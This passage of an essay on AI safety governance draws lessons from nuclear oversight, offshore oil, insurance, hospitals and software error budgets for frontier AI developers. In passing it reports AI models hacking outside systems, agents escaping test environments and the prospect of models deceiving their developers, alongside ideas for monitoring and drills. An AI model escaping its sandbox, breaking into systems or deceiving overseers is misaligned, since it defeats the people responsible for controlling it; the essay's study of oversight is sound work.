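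Companies may not need to settle this before they cooperate. People who disagree about extinction can agree that a model under test should not break into a stranger's computers, and the accord includes that aim. It will be harder to agree on how much evidence of danger should stop a project. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft fit to fly.

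### Regulators and insurers

The United States has no AI regulator comparable to the NRC, which stations permanent inspectors at nuclear plants and can withdraw a plant's operating licence. Governments can pressure AI developers in other ways, for example through export controls or the EU's AI Act.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards each level requires. At present, outside researchers usually arrive after something has gone wrong. Under the framework, independent examiners would work inside AI companies, so they could see important decisions as people make them.

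Supporters of self-regulation can reply that examiners would struggle to keep up. The NRC's resident inspector at Davis-Besse did not understand the acid on the reactor lid, although reactors change slowly and engineers had studied that danger for years. AI examiners would need to understand models that are only months old. RAND, which studied seven American security regimes, including those in nuclear power and health care, warns that very strict requirements could hold back innovation and small firms. But it doubts that companies under competitive pressure will regulate themselves adequately.

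One answer is to divide the work between private auditors and a government body. Hatz describes proposals in which the auditors would check a developer's management and security under public supervision, while the government body would itself test the models that matter most for safety. The NRC and INPO divided their work in a similar way, and each made the other more effective.

Insurers could add some of the pressure that regulators do not provide. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains how they do this for safety codes that have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. Insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and set their prices to match, so most governments adopt them. But as the title indicates, insurers have been withdrawing from AI. They have few past losses to base prices on, and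 a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

Nuclear owners had a similar problem, since serious accidents were too rare to price from experience. They formed their own mutual insurer, which used INPO's assessments. Frontier developers are few enough and rich enough to do the same. AI Frontiers argues for making insurance compulsory, because an insurer that has to pay for a disaster has a strong reason to inspect properly. This would probably work better for large accidents than for the very worst ones, which could cost more than the insurer and the developer have together.

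### Rivals, routines and people at risk

A visitor from one nuclear plant can judge another because the two do much the same work. AI developers could judge each other too, since they train models by similar methods, and four of them had trouble with tests from the same contractor. But they are also direct rivals, and an engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI to see how it handles alarms would also learn about its other work. Developers could limit peer visits to subjects such as test security, or rely on independent evaluators, as Anthropic has with METR. They would lose some of INPO's advantage, because visiting peers also learn good ideas they can use at their own organizations.

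The speed of change is a harder problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls an audit before release a "moving target". An INPO grade could remain informative for a year or more because the plant and most of its staff stayed the same. A grade for an AI company might be out of date after its next model, although how its managers treat bad news would probably change more slowly than its technology.

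Manheim's doubts are mostly about how people acquire safe habits. Pilots and reactor operators use checklists and practise for emergencies, and the repetition keeps danger in their minds. In AI, the risks that worry Manheim most are rare or still in the future, so there is less to practise. Most of the people who would suffer don't make the decisions, whereas a pilot shares the passengers' risk. The field also took many of its habits from universities, where few researchers had to consider the dangers of their work, and from startups that valued speed.

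Developers now face more risks they can practise for than they did when Manheim wrote. Staff can check every day that a test is cut off from the internet, and managers can hold a drill in which agents appear to have escaped. Kroll and colleagues also recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. This lets people voice doubts that might otherwise sound disloyal. None of these routines deals directly with a future model that skilfully deceives its developers, but a company that ignores today's alarms is unlikely to handle such a model well.

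The lack of personal danger may matter less than Manheim suggests. An overdose does not hurt the nurse who gives it, and hospitals have still improved. But nurses see their patients, while an engineer at an AI company may never meet anyone harmed by a model. Keystone's leaders faced a similar problem, so they told doctors and nurses the story of Josie King to make an infection rate feel like something that happened to a person.

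### What oil companies copied

After the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout killed 11 workers in 2010, the presidential commission on the spill urged oil companies to create a safety institute modeled on INPO. It saw difficulties, because oil companies competed with one another, were more varied than nuclear operators and might want to keep their technology secret. The commission also doubted that the American Petroleum Institute could be trusted with the job, because it was the industry's main lobbyist.

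In 2011 the American Petroleum Institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. The Center promotes good practice, gathers incident data from its members and publishes the combined figures. Federal rules require offshore operators to have their safety management systems audited, and the Center accredits the auditors. It has no equivalent of INPO's private grading meeting.

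Nobody has established how many accidents the Center prevented, so its example is weak evidence about whether INPO's methods would work elsewhere, but better evidence about which methods rivals will accept. Oil companies adopted audits and pooled data, which expose no company to its competitors, but not the grades or a fully independent inspectorate. The White House accord follows the same pattern.

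A supporter of the accord could fairly answer that audits and shared data are still worth having, and that federal rules gave the offshore audits some force. AI companies could start the same way. But the founders of an AI standards body would be wise to keep it separate from any organisation that lobbies for them, because its inspectors may have to tell the government that a member is dangerous.

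### A culture is not something to install

Kroll and colleagues warn AI companies against treating safety culture as a product. Following Susan Silbey, they complain that engineers talk about culture as if a company could install it like an operating system. A culture makes some actions possible, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one, but it does not guarantee that they happen. Whether the junior pilot succeeds depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a delay to avoid a crash.

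They give the example of an official critic, whose job is to look for flaws in a team's plans. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate had little effect if the others saw the role as a formality. A critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather in 1986 were free to object, but managers launched it anyway. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

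This criticism can go too far. INPO and the Keystone project suggest that managers can sometimes change a culture on purpose. James Reason thought managers could change what people do without first changing their values, and Kroll and colleagues give a good example from the software industry.

Large internet companies employ site reliability engineers to keep their services running. The company decides in advance how much failure it will accept from a service, called an error budget. If the service exceeds its budget, the engineers can delay new features until it is reliable again. Executives can often overrule them, but an override leads to a formal review, which is meant to discourage this. The budget works because leaders commit to it before they know which launch it will delay.

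An AI developer could make the same kind of commitment about safety, for example by deciding in advance how many unexplained escapes from test environments would halt a training run. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after severe alerts is a step in this direction. Executives have a commercial reason to honour an error budget for a website, because customers notice at once when it is down. A near miss in a laboratory, however, may not hurt the company's business until someone outside finds out. Kroll and colleagues therefore think that outside pressure, such as regulation, has to support these commitments where safety conflicts with a company's interests.

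### What hospitals can teach developers

A runaway agent is like a reactor accident because it is sudden and the developer can usually trace it. Much of the harm from AI is more like harm in hospitals, scattered among many people and hard to distinguish from misfortune. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that selected patients for extra care by using the cost of their past treatment to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had received less expensive treatment than white patients with the same illnesses, so the model underestimated their needs. Researchers had to compare large groups of patients to find this error, which no single patient could have noticed and reported.

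Developers who want to know how often their models do harm should therefore look for cases themselves rather than wait for complaints. They could adapt the two-stage review of medical records, with software searching a random sample for warning signs and trained people judging the cases it flags. Developers have better records than hospitals, because a computer can log every action an agent takes. They would need to protect users' privacy and keep the same definitions from year to year, or the trend would be unreliable. Someone other than the developer should draw the sample.

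Incident reports help people learn what went wrong, but the number of reports also depends on how candid people are, as Edmondson found on hospital wards. A regulator or journalist who ranks AI companies by how many incidents they disclose will therefore punish the honest ones. Hatz cites a recommendation that developers decide in advance which events they will report. This would make it harder to leave out an embarrassing one.

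Medicine also gives reason to be cautious about early success. The surgical checklist and Keystone's methods both achieved less when other health systems copied them. A new monitoring system or reporting rule at an AI company may likewise work best in the team that invented it, where people understand it and want it to succeed. Other companies should adopt promising measures without assuming they will get the same results. To test a measure, they could introduce it in some teams before others, as England did with its intensive care units.

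Hospitals also learned that blame easily falls on the last person involved in a mistake. Kroll and colleagues see the same pattern with AI. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing the road with a bicycle, and prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's system had also failed to recognise her. People who only supervise a machine tend to stop paying attention, so a human backup is often a poor safeguard. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines and a tired nurse misses it, disciplining the nurse does not fix the chatbot.

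An AI developer can reasonably argue that somebody has to make the final decision, and that an expert who ignores an obvious warning deserves some of the blame. David Marx's test for hospitals allows for this, since it reserves punishment for recklessness. But the developer should still have to show that the person checking its product had enough time and information to catch the error.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

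Developers increasingly have several AI agents work together, and a team of agents could have some of the faults of a badly run organisation. Each agent might assume that another was checking the work, and so ignore a problem or pass it on. Adding more agents to criticise the work would not necessarily help, because they might make the same assumption.

A developer could instead name one agent as the safety lead, or have the coordinating agent write a safety specification for the others. The VA's hospitals similarly make one named person, rather than a committee, responsible for each remedy. At Babcock & Wilcox, ten people had a copy of Bert Dunn's warning, but nobody was responsible for acting on it.

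The comparison may help developers design teams of agents, but it doesn't mean that agents have a safety culture. Fear of punishment and loyalty to colleagues explain much of what people in hospitals and power plants do, but developers need not assume that either affects an agent. Agents that report problems might do so because they learned from text written by people who did, or because of how the developer divided the task. Developers can also run the same task many times with and without a safety lead, which no hospital could do with its staff. Such experiments could show which arrangements work in a given setting. A person at the company would still have to act on what the safety lead reported.
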